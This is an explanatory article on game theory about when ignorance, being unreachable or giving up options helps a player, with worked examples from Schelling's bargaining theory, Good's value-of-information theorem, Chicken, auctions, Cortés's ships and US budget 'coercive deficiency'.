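# Strategic advantage from ignorance, unreachability and self-imposed incapacity

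## Why having less can help in a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In such situations, an agent, such as a person, firm, government or computer program, can sometimes gain by knowing less, being unable to receive messages, or having fewer options. It gains because the other parties notice the limitation and act differently. For example, a buyer whose employer has forbidden him to go above a certain sum may get a house for that sum, when a buyer free to go higher would have paid more. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), with examples ranging from wage talks to the threat of massive retaliation.

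The idea that having less can help is odd because it looks false for anyone making a decision without other players. A diner who picks the best dish from a menu of five does at least as well as one who has only four of those dishes to choose from, since she can ignore the fifth. Information seems to work the same way because, as the statistician Leonard Savage wrote in a passage Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, "the person is free to ignore the observation."

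### Free information for a lone decision-maker

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a note proving that a rational decision-maker should always take free information before choosing. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces forerunners of the proof to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

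A small bet shows how the proof works. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow imagine a bettor who can stake a dollar at even odds on a horse, Red Rum, and a tipster who will give a forecast for free. Suppose the tipster forecasts a win half the time. The bettor thinks Red Rum has a 0.8 chance of winning if the tipster forecasts a win and a 0.3 chance if the tipster forecasts a loss, which makes 0.55 overall. The table splits the expected profit from each act according to the tip. Each entry is the probability of the tip multiplied by the expected profit given that tip.

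| | Tip: win | Tip: lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | +$0.30 | −$0.20 | +$0.10 |
| Don't bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Better act for each tip | +$0.30 | $0 | +$0.30 |

A bettor who refuses to listen must pick one row and take its total, and the best total is 10 cents. A bettor who listens picks the better entry in each column, stakes the dollar only after a favourable tip, and expects 30 cents. Whatever the numbers, choosing column by column cannot do worse than choosing one row for all the columns. Write f(j, k) for the entry in the row of act j and the column of observation k, and Good's theorem is the inequality

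Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

Looking before choosing and choosing without looking do equally well on average only when the same act is best after every possible observation. Otherwise looking first is strictly better on average, though a particular observation can still mislead.

The proof needs more assumptions than it seems to, and Skyrms lists the main ones in *The Value of Knowledge*. The decision-maker maximises expected utility in Savage's sense, with probabilities for the states of the world that do not depend on the act. She is certain that she will update by conditionalization, which means replacing each probability with the probability given what she has learned, and that she will then choose the best act. Finally, looking does not change the facts. Skyrms illustrates this last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, uses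 it up by lighting it to check that it works.

Philosophers have found exceptions to the theorem even for a lone agent. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that someone who is unsure whether she will update correctly can have good reason to refuse free evidence. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand can point in sixty directions, and an observer who can judge its position only to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the observer favours "even" when the answer is "odd", and she is misled in the same way at every other position. If she is offered two 60-cent tickets, one paying a dollar on "odd" and the other a dollar on "even", she always buys the losing one after looking. Ahmed and Salow concede that their description of what the observer learns is open to dispute. Wheeler argues that the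 theorem fails for people whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers. These exceptions all depend on how the decision-maker perceives, represents or processes evidence, and the theorem still holds for a lone agent without these problems.

A second party creates another problem, because the facts that looking must not change include what other people will do. If they can see that an agent has looked, or could look, they may choose differently. Good's inequality compares two ways of choosing from the same table, but the informed agent would then face a table with different numbers from the uninformed agent's. As Savage said, the informed player can still ignore what she knows, but the others have no reason to believe that she will.

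### Two drivers on one road

Chicken is the simplest game in which to watch this happen. Two drivers head straight at each other; each would like the other to swerve, and both dread the crash. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, compared it to what eminent statesmen were doing with hundreds of millions of lives. Give the outcomes numbers, with driver A's payoff first:

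| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has two obvious equilibria: A goes straight and B swerves, or the reverse. Each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which will occur.

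In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Let p be the probability that B goes straight. If A swerves, A gets −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of −p. If A goes straight, A gets +1 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, an average of 1 − 11p. A is willing to randomise only if these averages are equal, and −p = 1 − 11p gives p = 0.1. The same calculation applies to B. So each driver goes straight one time in ten and expects −0.1, and they crash one time in a hundred. This is the natural prediction for two evenly matched drivers with no way to settle who yields, although both would do better not to play.

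These calculations assume that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that both drivers know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Otherwise A could not work out B's choice, because that choice depends on what B expects A to do.

Suppose A rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window, as a driver does in Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment*, and B sees this. B now gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, so B swerves. A expected −0.1 when both options were open, but now gets +1, the best result in the table. A could always have gone straight, so removing the wheel gave A no new option. It helped A by changing B's estimate of what A would do. The diner's argument about the longer menu fails here because it applies only when everyone else's behaviour stays fixed.

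Game theorists call A's step a commitment, meaning a move that removes or penalises one's own later options in order to change what others do. The two drivers' combined payoff is slightly higher than before because nobody crashes, but B's own payoff falls from −0.1 to −1.

### Weakness as bargaining strength

Schelling's essay extends the point from cars to bargaining, in particular to the part where more for one side means less for the other. Any price between the lowest a seller would take and the highest a buyer would pay is better for both than no sale, and each side knows that the other would give way if it had to. Schelling thought the logic of that situation didn't determine a price, so he looked to the tactics for what would. He wrote that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and he was interested in tactics in which a bargainer voluntarily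 and irreversibly gives up freedom of choice.

His main example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows better. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party: he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 he would now gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. His refusal is sincere, he can prove it by showing the contract, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. (Schelling allows that the seller may be angry enough to keep it.)

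The bet works because it costs the buyer nothing so long as it succeeds. Some other ways of making his refusal sincere would not help him. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house would then be worth only $16,000 to him. But he would be paying $16,000 for a house worth $16,000 to him, which leaves him no better off than if he had paid the higher price.

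Schelling argued more broadly that skill, wealth and self-control are sometimes handicaps in bargaining. A government that cannot collect its taxes may receive aid that a better-run one would not. Union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation lose some of their own power to settle, and management then faces a strike that the leaders can no longer call off. These examples illustrate his argument, but he cautioned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic by calculation, by instinct or by accident. The same caution applies to judging whether another party's apparent helplessness is real.

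### Options, contact and knowledge

Self-imposed incapacity means deliberately giving up the power to do something one could otherwise have done. The driver without a steering wheel has done this, and so has the owner of a truck, mentioned by Schelling, with a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. A robber who believes the sign gains nothing by threatening the driver.

An agent can make itself unreachable, so that it cannot receive messages, including threats, offers or news of another's commitment. It keeps every option it had, but the other side loses the means to influence its choice. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, remarks that extortion requires some way to tell the victim the alternatives. In Chicken, suppose B is the one about to throw out a steering wheel. If A can see it, A has to swerve and gets −1. If A cannot see it, and B knows that,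 throwing out the wheel has no effect on A, and the drivers are back in the original game, where the mixed equilibrium gives A −0.1.

A player can also give up knowledge. Strategic ignorance is choosing not to learn something because others will act differently if one does not know it. Wheeler's example is the used-car market described by the economist George Akerlof, in which buyers stay away because dealers know which cars are bad and buyers do not. Dealers usually respond by certifying the cars and offering warranties, but Wheeler points out that the market would, in principle, also recover if dealers knew as little as their customers. A dealer's extra information hurts him because buyers know he has it. Game theorists have formal examples in which a player's equilibrium payoff falls when she learns a fact and her rival knows she has learned it.

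Ignorance, unreachability and self-imposed incapacity overlap, since someone who can't receive messages also doesn't learn what they contain. They differ in how easily an agent can adopt them at the last minute. A driver playing chicken can throw out the steering wheel at any time before the cars meet, and a negotiator can leave town on the morning of the talks. Knowledge is harder to discard because, in Schelling's words, no player can "persuasively commit himself to forget something". An agent that wants to benefit from ignorance therefore generally has to refuse the information before it arrives.

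### What to ask before giving something up

Having less can help an agent only if the other side can still respond. A storm does not respond, and neither does a party that has already made its move. Schelling observes that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender is already bound to carry out the threat. When nobody is left to respond, the agent is deciding alone, so Good's theorem applies and giving up information or options can only hurt.

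The other side must also know of the sacrifice to respond to it. If A throws out the wheel while B is looking elsewhere, B still goes straight one time in ten. A then expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, the same as before, but the risk of a crash has risen from 1% to 10%. Schelling calls it a "needless surrender of flexibility" to make a commitment that the other party cannot see and understand. B doesn't have to be certain that A will go straight, though. With these payoffs, B does better to swerve if B thinks the chance is above 10%.

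The advantage also depends on whether anyone can undo the commitment. A spare wheel under the seat would spoil A's position if B knew about it. In the house sale, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. The third party has reason to agree, because the bet pays nothing if the seller settles for $16,000. Schelling concluded that most contractual commitments only move the negotiation to another person, and that they help to the extent that this person is hard to reach or has little to gain by giving way.

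Finally, the sacrifice may fail even when the other side has seen it and nobody can reverse it. B may panic, misjudge the distance, or throw out a wheel at the same moment. If r is the chance that B does not swerve, a driver without a wheel has an expected payoff of 1 − 11r, which is better than the −0.1 of the original game only if r is below 10%. If the crash were ten times worse, at −100, r would have to be below 1%.

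## Working out whether less information would help

When a driver in Chicken throws out the steering wheel, only her options change. The effect of information is harder to assess, because a player who knows more can make her choice depend on what she knows, and the other players adjust to that. We can find out whether she would do better without the information by solving the game once with it and once without it, then comparing her payoffs.

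The analysis compares two versions of a game, one in which a player has the information and one in which she doesn't. Each version specifies who moves when, what each player knows at that moment, and the payoffs from every outcome. The value of the information to her is her equilibrium payoff in the version with it minus her equilibrium payoff in the version without it. By Good's theorem, this value is never negative for a lone decision-maker, but it can be negative in a game. The last step is to check whether the other players know which version they are in, because both equilibria assume that they do.

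### A card game solved twice

Sarah Auster and Jason Dana describe a game with a single card, which is equally likely to be red or black. Player A names a colour aloud, and then player B names one. If both are right, each gets 1. If only one is right, that player gets 50 and the other gets nothing. If both are wrong, both get nothing.

Suppose neither player has seen the card and A says "red". If B also says "red", B has a 50% chance of getting 1, an average of 0.5. If B says "black", B has a 50% chance of getting 50, an average of 25. B therefore says "black", so one of them is certain to win the 50 and each wins 25 on average.

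Now suppose A has seen the card and B knows this. A gets nothing from a wrong call whatever B does, so A names the true colour. B can work this out and so trusts A's call. Copying it gives B 1 and contradicting it gives B 0, so B copies and each gets 1. The value of the information to A is 1 − 25 = −24. Promising to ignore the card and call a colour at random would not help A, because after seeing a red card A does better by saying "red".

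The same reasoning gives the average payoffs in the other cases.

| Who has seen the card | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 25 |
| A, and B knows it | 1 | 1 |
| A, and B thinks nobody has | 50 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| Both, and both know it | 1 | 1 |

B can safely look at the card if A has not. B speaks last, so nobody can respond to what B knows, and the result is the same whether or not A knows B has looked. B gains only 0.5 from looking, while A loses almost everything.

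### Leaving a report unread

In the card game, A's knowledge hurts A because A's call reveals it to B. Information can also do harm when the other side never learns what it contains. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2021) gives the example of a government agency that wants to buy internet connectivity. The agency can't tell which of two technical solutions it needs, but it can publish a report on its operations from which bidders could tell. A small firm can invest in equipment for one of the solutions, or invest in nothing and bid high. A large firm makes no special investment and only chooses between a high and a low bid. The small firm's payoff comes first.

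| | Large firm bids high | Large firm bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm invests in the right solution | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Small firm does not invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Small firm invests in the wrong solution | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If the small firm has read the report, its best choice is to invest in the right solution, whether the large firm bids high or low. The large firm expects this and bids low, and each firm gets 1. If the small firm has not read the report, a blind investment is right half of the time. It averages 1.5 against a high bid and −0.5 against a low one, and not investing is better in both cases. The small firm therefore does not invest, the large firm can safely bid high, and each gets 2. The report lowers the small firm's payoff by 1, even though it is free and accurate.

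The large firm only needs to predict that a rival who has read the report will invest, even if it doesn't know which solution the agency wants. Taneva and Wiseman suggest that the small firm could show its ignorance by submitting its bid before the report comes out or immediately afterwards. The agency is worse off, since it wanted two low bids and the right equipment and now gets neither.

A player can lose almost all of her payoff by knowing more. Wheeler works through a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players each get 2 when neither knows the state of the world. The second player's best choice is then a moderate one that also suits the first. If she learns the state, she has a greedier choice that would give her 3 and the first player nothing. The first player, knowing that she has learned it, chooses a safe option that gives him 1 and her 3ε, where ε can be any number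 between 0 and ½. She therefore gets at most 1.5 and possibly almost nothing.

### Who can be hurt, and when nobody can

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, showed by examples that almost every pattern is possible. Information can help both players, help only the one who receives it, help only the one who does not, or hurt both. In Osborne's game it hurts both, and B's look at the card helps only B. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) describes a static contest between two teams in which every decision-maker does worse with better information, even though that information depends only on chance events.

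*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which one player's information helps only the other player. It uses the Cournot duopoly, a standard model in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm sees the other's output before choosing its own, the leader makes 6 units, the follower's best reply is 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The follower therefore earns 7 less when it sees the leader's output. Ignoring that output would not help, because making 4 units against the leader's 6 would earn the follower only 8. The leader has a first-mover advantage, meaning a gain from acting first when the other party sees the action and must adapt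 to it.

Since information can move payoffs in all these directions, someone who controls what the players learn has power over a game without taking part in it. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, call such a person a maven. They define the inducible set as all the outcomes that the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players, and they use this set to derive a formula for the value of the maven's information. In the card game, a maven who has seen the card could leave the players with 25 each by staying silent, or reduce their payoffs to 1 each by openly showing the card to A. Both players would pay to prevent that, and B would also pay up to 0.5 to see the card.

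The only class of games that Bassan and colleagues found to escape these effects is zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, note that such games have a single equilibrium payoff and that a player's payoff never falls when she learns more. This is because her equilibrium payoff in a two-player zero-sum game is the most she can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does. She can always ignore extra information and play as before, so having it cannot lower that guarantee. This holds even if her opponent knows exactly what she has seen, because the guarantee already allows for his best reply. In two-player poker, for example, a player could openly look at one of her opponent's cards without lowering her expected winnings.

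An opponent in such a game has a strong incentive to withhold information. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026) analyses a sender who commits in advance to a rule for what to tell a receiver. In equilibrium, the sender reveals everything when their interests coincide and nothing useful when they are directly opposed.

The zero-sum exception holds only if the players start from the same probabilities. If two people disagree about whether a horse will win and bet against each other at even odds, the bet is zero-sum, but both expect to gain because each thinks the odds favour her. Both would turn down a reliable forecast before the bet, because it would end their disagreement, and then they would no longer bet. Bassan and colleagues found that even a small departure from common beliefs, or from strictly opposed payoffs, can lead players to reject information.

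More information also doesn't hurt players with the same interests, provided they reach the best equilibrium. Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, consider games in which, once the players have the information, one feasible combination of payoffs is at least as good for everyone as any other. They proved that some equilibrium gives these payoffs, and that no equilibrium under coarser information, which lumps together situations that the original information separates, gives any player more. Two friends who want to meet at whichever of two cafés is open satisfy the condition. They could still fail to reach the best outcome, because it need not be the only equilibrium.

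Scarsini and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a set of feasible payoffs contains no combination that is best for everyone, some game with exactly that set has an equilibrium under coarser information that one player strictly prefers to every equilibrium under finer information. Finer information is not harmful in every such game. A quick first check is whether all parties rank the same outcome first. If they do, the best equilibrium cannot improve when they know less. Otherwise, someone has to solve the game with both the coarser and the finer information.

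Bertschinger and colleagues reached a more sweeping conclusion by studying small changes to a game. They describe a game by a list of numbers, θ, which can include how noisy each player's information is. Let V(θ) be a player's equilibrium payoff and f(θ) the amount of information she gets, measured by how far her observations shift her probabilities on average. For a small change δθ, the value per unit of information is

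⟨grad V, δθ⟩ / ⟨grad f, δθ⟩.

Here grad V is the direction in which her payoff rises fastest, grad f is the direction in which her information rises fastest, and the angle brackets measure how far δθ goes in each direction. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change gives her more information and a lower payoff. With several numbers in the list, they would be the same only by chance, so almost every game can have a negative value of information if any change to θ is allowed.

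The harmful change may alter several features of the game at once, while a real player usually chooses something narrower, such as whether to open one envelope. Bertschinger and colleagues note that their result can fail when there are limits on how the game may change. So a player deciding whether to open a particular envelope still needs the two calculations.

### Neyman's objection

Solving a game once with A informed and once with A uninformed changes B's beliefs about A as well as A's knowledge. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that comparing the equilibria of two different games is therefore the wrong way to value information. He placed both versions inside one larger game, so that one player's information could improve while everyone else's stayed the same. He proved that a player whose information improves this way cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

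In the card game, let q be the probability B assigns to A having seen the card. If B contradicts A's call, B gets an average of 25 when A was guessing and 0 when A knew, or 25(1 − q) overall. If B copies the call, B gets 0.5 when A was guessing and 1 when A knew, or 0.5(1 − q) + q. Contradicting is better as long as q is below 49/51, about 96%. A's average payoffs are then as follows.

| | B contradicts (q below 96%) | B copies (q above 96%) |
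|---|---|---|
| A has seen the card | 50 | 1 |
| A has not seen the card | 25 | 0.5 |

In either column, seeing the card doubles A's payoff. A loses only when B's suspicion rises past 96%, and does so whether or not A has looked. The drop from 25 to 1 in the original comparison combines a gain from knowing the colour with a much larger loss from B's knowing that A knows it. Bassan and colleagues likewise hold that what matters in a game is what the players know about each other's knowledge.

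Neyman's argument shows that looking at information cannot hurt a player if she can do it without anyone else knowing or suspecting, and that she may lose something by refusing to look. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues make a related point in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*. In standard economic models, they note, an agent has no meaningful reason to ignore information that is free to get and use, because it could always look in private. If an employer keeps a report from its own negotiator and the other side doesn't find out, the employer has made the negotiator less effective and gained nothing in return.

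The argument does not show that a player should look when others are watching. If B can see whether A looks, A has to choose between 25 and 1 and cannot get the 50 in the table. Taneva and Wiseman meet Neyman's demand for a single game by adding an opening stage in which each player publicly decides whether to look. In the procurement example, the small firm's best opening move is still to leave the report unread. Taneva and Wiseman assume that the other players observe each player's decision and that nobody can reverse it. Without those assumptions, they point out, looking would be at least as good as not looking, whatever the others did.

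This puts honest people at a disadvantage. Suppose A could peek at the card without B seeing. Peeking is better for A in both columns, so B expects it and copies A's call. If A promises not to peek and keeps the promise, A gets 0.5, the lowest figure in the table. To benefit from ignorance in this game, A needs to convince B that A had no opportunity to look, or at least leave B thinking there is more than a 4% chance that A didn't.

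### Knowing the facts but not the partner

Even when information does not reduce a player's own payoff, it may not give her an advantage over someone who knows less. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, describe two people who each decide whether to invest in a project. If both invest, each gets θ, the project's quality. Someone who invests alone gets θ − 1, and someone who stays out gets 0. Quality is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2. The middle value can be anything between ½ and 1, and 0.75 is used here.

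One player, the insider, knows the quality exactly. Her partner gets only a good or a bad signal. The signal is always bad when quality is −1, always good when it is 2, and equally likely to be either when it is 0.75. The game has one equilibrium, which they find by removing choices that cannot be best:

1. The insider invests when quality is 2 and stays out when it is −1, whatever her partner does.
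2. After a bad signal, quality is −1 with probability ⅔, so the partner stays out. After a good signal, it is 2 with probability ⅔, so the partner invests.
3. When quality is 0.75, the insider knows that her partner is equally likely to invest or stay out. Investing pays her ½ × 0.75 + ½ × (−0.25) = 0.25, so she invests.

The players do equally well when quality is −1 or 2. When it is 0.75, the partner gets 0.75 half of the time and nothing otherwise, so he averages 0.375, compared with the insider's 0.25. The insider knows the project's quality but cannot predict what her partner will do, while the partner knows much less about the project but can tell, after a good signal, that the insider will invest. In this example the insider would gain by trading her perfect knowledge of the project for a look at her partner's signal, because the two would then always act together and she too would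 average 0.375.

Awaya and Krishna proved a similar result for a continuous range of qualities. It requires wide uncertainty about quality and a signal that switches sharply from bad to good at some quality between ½ and 1. If the switch comes below ½, the insider earns more once the signal is sharp enough. They stress that their result compares two players and does not measure the value of information to one of them, so it does not show that the insider should have stayed ignorant.

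The same example shows why the value of information is sometimes undefined. Suppose the partner also learned the exact quality, and both players knew this. When quality is 0.75, the game would have one equilibrium in which both invest and get 0.75 each, and another in which both stay out and get 0. The partner averaged 0.375 before, so the information is worth +0.375 to the partner in the first equilibrium and −0.375 in the second. As in Chicken, the payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium to expect.

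Bertschinger and colleagues identify this as a general obstacle to extending the value of information from one player to several. They deal with it by following one equilibrium as the game changes slightly, which doesn't help someone facing a large change. Scarsini and colleagues use a stricter test for harm, in which an equilibrium with less information must be better than every equilibrium with more. Someone deciding whether to refuse information could use a cautious version of this test and refuse only if the worst equilibrium without the information is better than the best one with it. The card game passes because the only prediction is 25 without the information and 1 with it. If a case fails, more algebra won't settle the decision, because it depends on what the players expect of each other.

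### Public information in an auction

Public information reaches all the players, so Neyman's theorem about improving one player's information does not apply. Public information can help or hurt the players, and Einy, Shitovitz and Moreno, for example, worked out conditions that determine which happens in a Cournot duopoly with uncertain demand or costs.

Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, tested whether people recognise harmful public information when offered it. They used a first-price auction, in which bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Two bidders who don't know each other's valuations both have reason to bid well below their own, but if they do know them, the bidder with the higher valuation should bid just above the other's valuation and keep only the difference between the two.

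Jamison and Karlan show that expected profits are the same with and without the information if the bidders' valuations are independent draws from a range that both know. They expect ignorance to help when the bidders don't know the range and their valuations tend to be close together. The experiment met these conditions, with pairs of valuations such as 65 and 63 or 50 and 49.

The experiment recruited 124 people at the University of California, Berkeley. They first answered questions about risk, and most then stayed for the auction. Each bid in ten rounds against changing partners, without learning earlier bids or results. Before the bidding, participants said whether they would rather see both valuations or only their own, and how many dollars that preference was worth to them. A computer then assigned the condition at random. Those who got the condition they preferred paid the sum they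 had named, and those who didn't received that sum, which made exaggerating risky.

Public information cost bidders about a quarter of their profits. Those who saw both valuations earned $5.91 on average, while those who saw only their own earned $8.04. The gap appeared in the first round and was still there in the tenth. Competition was milder than theory predicts, since perfectly competitive bidding with public information would have left each bidder with an average of only $2.85 on the ten pairs of valuations used.

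Many bidders wanted the public information anyway. Jamison and Karlan write that about half preferred it, although 72 of the 105 bidders in their results table (69%) did. Those 72 averaged $5.59 when they got it and $8.01 when they did not, so they were not unusually good at using it.

Jamison and Karlan suggest that these bidders disliked ambiguity, meaning uncertainty in which even the probabilities are unknown. In the first part of the experiment, participants had chosen between betting on an urn with a stated mix of red and black balls and one with an unknown mix. Those who avoided the unknown urn were more likely to want the public information, even after controlling for attitudes to risk. But the correlation was modest, at 0.234. People who rounded their bids to multiples of 5 or 10 also tended to prefer public information, so some may simply have wanted an easier problem. Others may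 not have realised that the information would lower their profits, and without feedback they had little chance to find out. A referee proposed telling participants the average profits from earlier rounds and letting them choose again, which would help to separate mistakes from a real preference for knowing.

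## Giving up options

Giving up an option is usually easier to analyse than giving up information. The other side predicts what an agent will do in each situation and chooses its best reply. If the agent loses the option it would have taken, its behaviour changes, and the other side's best reply may change too. Losing an option that nobody expected it to use makes no difference.

### An army burns its bridge

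Schelling mentions burning one's bridges as a way to undo an opponent, and an example shows why it can work. An army holds ground that is worth 4 to it, and its only way to retreat is a bridge over the river behind it. An enemy can advance or stay away. If the enemy advances and the army retreats, the enemy gains 4 and the army gets 0. If they fight, each gets −2.

| | Enemy advances | Enemy stays away |
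|---|---|---|
| Bridge standing | Army retreats: 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| Bridge burned | Army fights: −2, −2 | 4, 0 |

While the bridge stands, the army does better by retreating than by fighting, so the enemy expects a retreat and advances. The army could announce that it will fight, but the enemy has no reason to believe it. Once the bridge is gone, the army can't retreat, so it will fight if the enemy advances. The enemy would get −2 by advancing and 0 by staying away, so it stays away, and the army keeps its ground.

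The enemy may still attack, perhaps because it has not noticed the fire or has orders to advance regardless. If the chance of this is p, the army's expected payoff from burning the bridge is 4(1 − p) − 2p = 4 − 6p. Leaving the bridge standing gives the army 0, so burning it is better only if p is below two thirds.

That threshold assumes that the enemy was certain to advance while the bridge stood. If the chance of an advance was only a, the army could expect 4(1 − a) without burning the bridge. Burning it is then better only if p is below 2a/3, which means that burning must cut the chance of attack by more than a third. An army that faces a 50% chance of attack should burn its bridge only if that would bring the chance below 33%.

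The enemy must also have an acceptable alternative to fighting. In the table, it loses nothing by staying away. If staying away left it with −3, perhaps because it had no food where it was, it would attack even a trapped army. Schelling similarly writes of nuclear deterrence that an opponent with no tolerable way out may "react like a trapped lion".

### Cortés and his ships

In the most famous story of a burned bridge, the Spanish commander Hernán Cortés burned his fleet on the Mexican coast in 1519, so that his men had to conquer the Aztec empire or die. The historian Federico Navarrete (2019) writes in *Destruir las naves, una decisión estratégica* that Cortés didn't burn any of the ships. He had holes made in the hulls, used some of the timber to fortify his settlement at Veracruz, and kept the metal fittings, which he could not have replaced in Mexico. A year and a half later, the Spaniards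 used the fittings in a small fleet built to attack the Aztec capital across its lake. They could also have used the fittings to build ships for the voyage home.

Navarrete's account also differs from the bridge example in its target, which was mainly Cortés's own men. Many of them wanted to return to Cuba, and some were loyal to its governor, Diego Velázquez, whose orders Cortés had defied. Disabling the ships took away their option to retreat. Navarrete does not list frightening the Aztecs among the purposes. Cortés and his captains, who probably agreed to the plan, gave up little themselves, because Velázquez would have had them executed as rebels if they had gone back.

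Even this version rests on disputed sources. Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, calls the destruction of the ships "alleged" and treats it as part of a legend that admirers of Cortés built up over centuries. Atilano Gutiérrez (2026), in *¡A quemar las naves!*, writes that people asking Philip II for favours in the late sixteenth century used the story to support their requests, whether or not it was true. The case is therefore weak evidence that an army can make an enemy back down by destroying its own means of retreat.

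### The house-sale bet and its undoing

Schelling's house buyer values a house at $20,000 but arranges to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. This changes his incentives without physically removing an option. He can still sign a contract at a higher price, but it would cost him more than $21,000 in total.

The forfeit must be at least $4,000 to rule out every price above $16,000, because without the bet the buyer would gain almost $4,000 by paying just over $16,000. If the forfeit were $3,000, he would still gain from any price below $17,000, and the seller could hold out for nearly that much.

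The seller's best response is still to buy out the third party. Suppose the seller offers him $500 to cancel the bet and threatens to sell for $16,000 if he refuses. Accepting is better for him because he would collect nothing from a sale at that price. The buyer can then pay up to $20,000, and if the price settles at $18,000, the seller has paid $500 to get $2,000 more.

The bet is a weak commitment because the $5,000 would only move from one person to another. The buyer, seller and third party together have as much to gain from a sale as the buyer and seller had before the bet, so the three of them can agree to cancel it. Schelling suggests betting with someone who is hard to reach, or with many people at once. A buyer who stakes his reputation on not paying more is in a stronger position, since there is nobody the seller can pay to restore it.

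Schelling also describes an arrangement in which the third party pays in advance. Suppose a supplier and its only customer have $100 of profit to divide. For $95, the supplier sells an investor the right to a $100 royalty if the deal goes through. The supplier keeps the $95 either way, but it can now afford to trade only if the customer leaves it the whole $100. If the customer gives in, the investor makes $5. But if the customer can reach the investor, it can demand that he give up part of the royalty, threatening otherwise to call off the deal and leave him with a $95 loss. Schelling imagines firms that specialise in buying such royalties and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

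### Negotiators who cannot concede

A bargainer can also send someone who lacks the authority to give way. In one of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay up to $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for several months. This works only if the other side can see the limit and nobody can change it before time runs out. Similarly, American diplomats can hold firm on a tariff if a law fixes their position and Congress clearly won't return in time to amend it.

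Other agents are useful because their incentives differ from those of the person they represent. A motorist who threatens to sue over a minor collision may not seem serious, because the case could cost him more than it is worth. An insurance company has more reason to go to court, since backing down would weaken its position in later claims.

Union leaders can limit their own authority by changing what their members expect. Suppose they want $2 an hour and expect management to offer $1.60. They tell the members that the company can afford $2 and that any negotiator who gets less is incompetent. If the leaders then settled for less, they would lose their jobs or control of the union.

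This only works if the members can find out what the leaders demanded and what they got. Management can respond by insisting on secret talks, or by offering fringe benefits that nobody can easily convert into an hourly wage. The leaders can then claim to have met their target, which makes settling easier but weakens their original commitment.

### Spending the budget early

Schelling supports these tactics with examples but does not measure how often they succeed. US government budgets provide a longer record of a related tactic, which the economist Arthur Smithies called "coercive deficiency". An agency spends its annual budget early in the year and then asks for more. By then it cannot keep its services running without the money, so legislators must either provide it or let the services stop.

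The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reports that agencies did this for years and that Congress often paid. Some agencies also accepted unpaid work from people who would later expect pay. In 1884, temporary staff at the government's Indian Office asked Congress for wages that the office had no funds to pay. Congress paid them and generally banned such arrangements.

The tactic works only if the funder is unwilling to lose the service and the agency is free to overspend. Congress began restricting overspending in 1870 with the first of a set of laws known as the Antideficiency Act. Officials who wilfully spend money that Congress has not provided can now face up to two years in prison. Schelling mentions another remedy, releasing the budget in instalments so that an agency cannot spend it all at once.

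Congress can also hold out longer than an agency using the tactic expects. Since a legal opinion in 1980, most agency work has had to stop when annual funding lapses. By October 2025 Congress and the president had enacted none of the twelve regular spending bills, and the resulting shutdown lasted 42 days. No agency engineered that shutdown, which arose from a dispute over the whole budget, but it shows that halting services does not always bring funding quickly.

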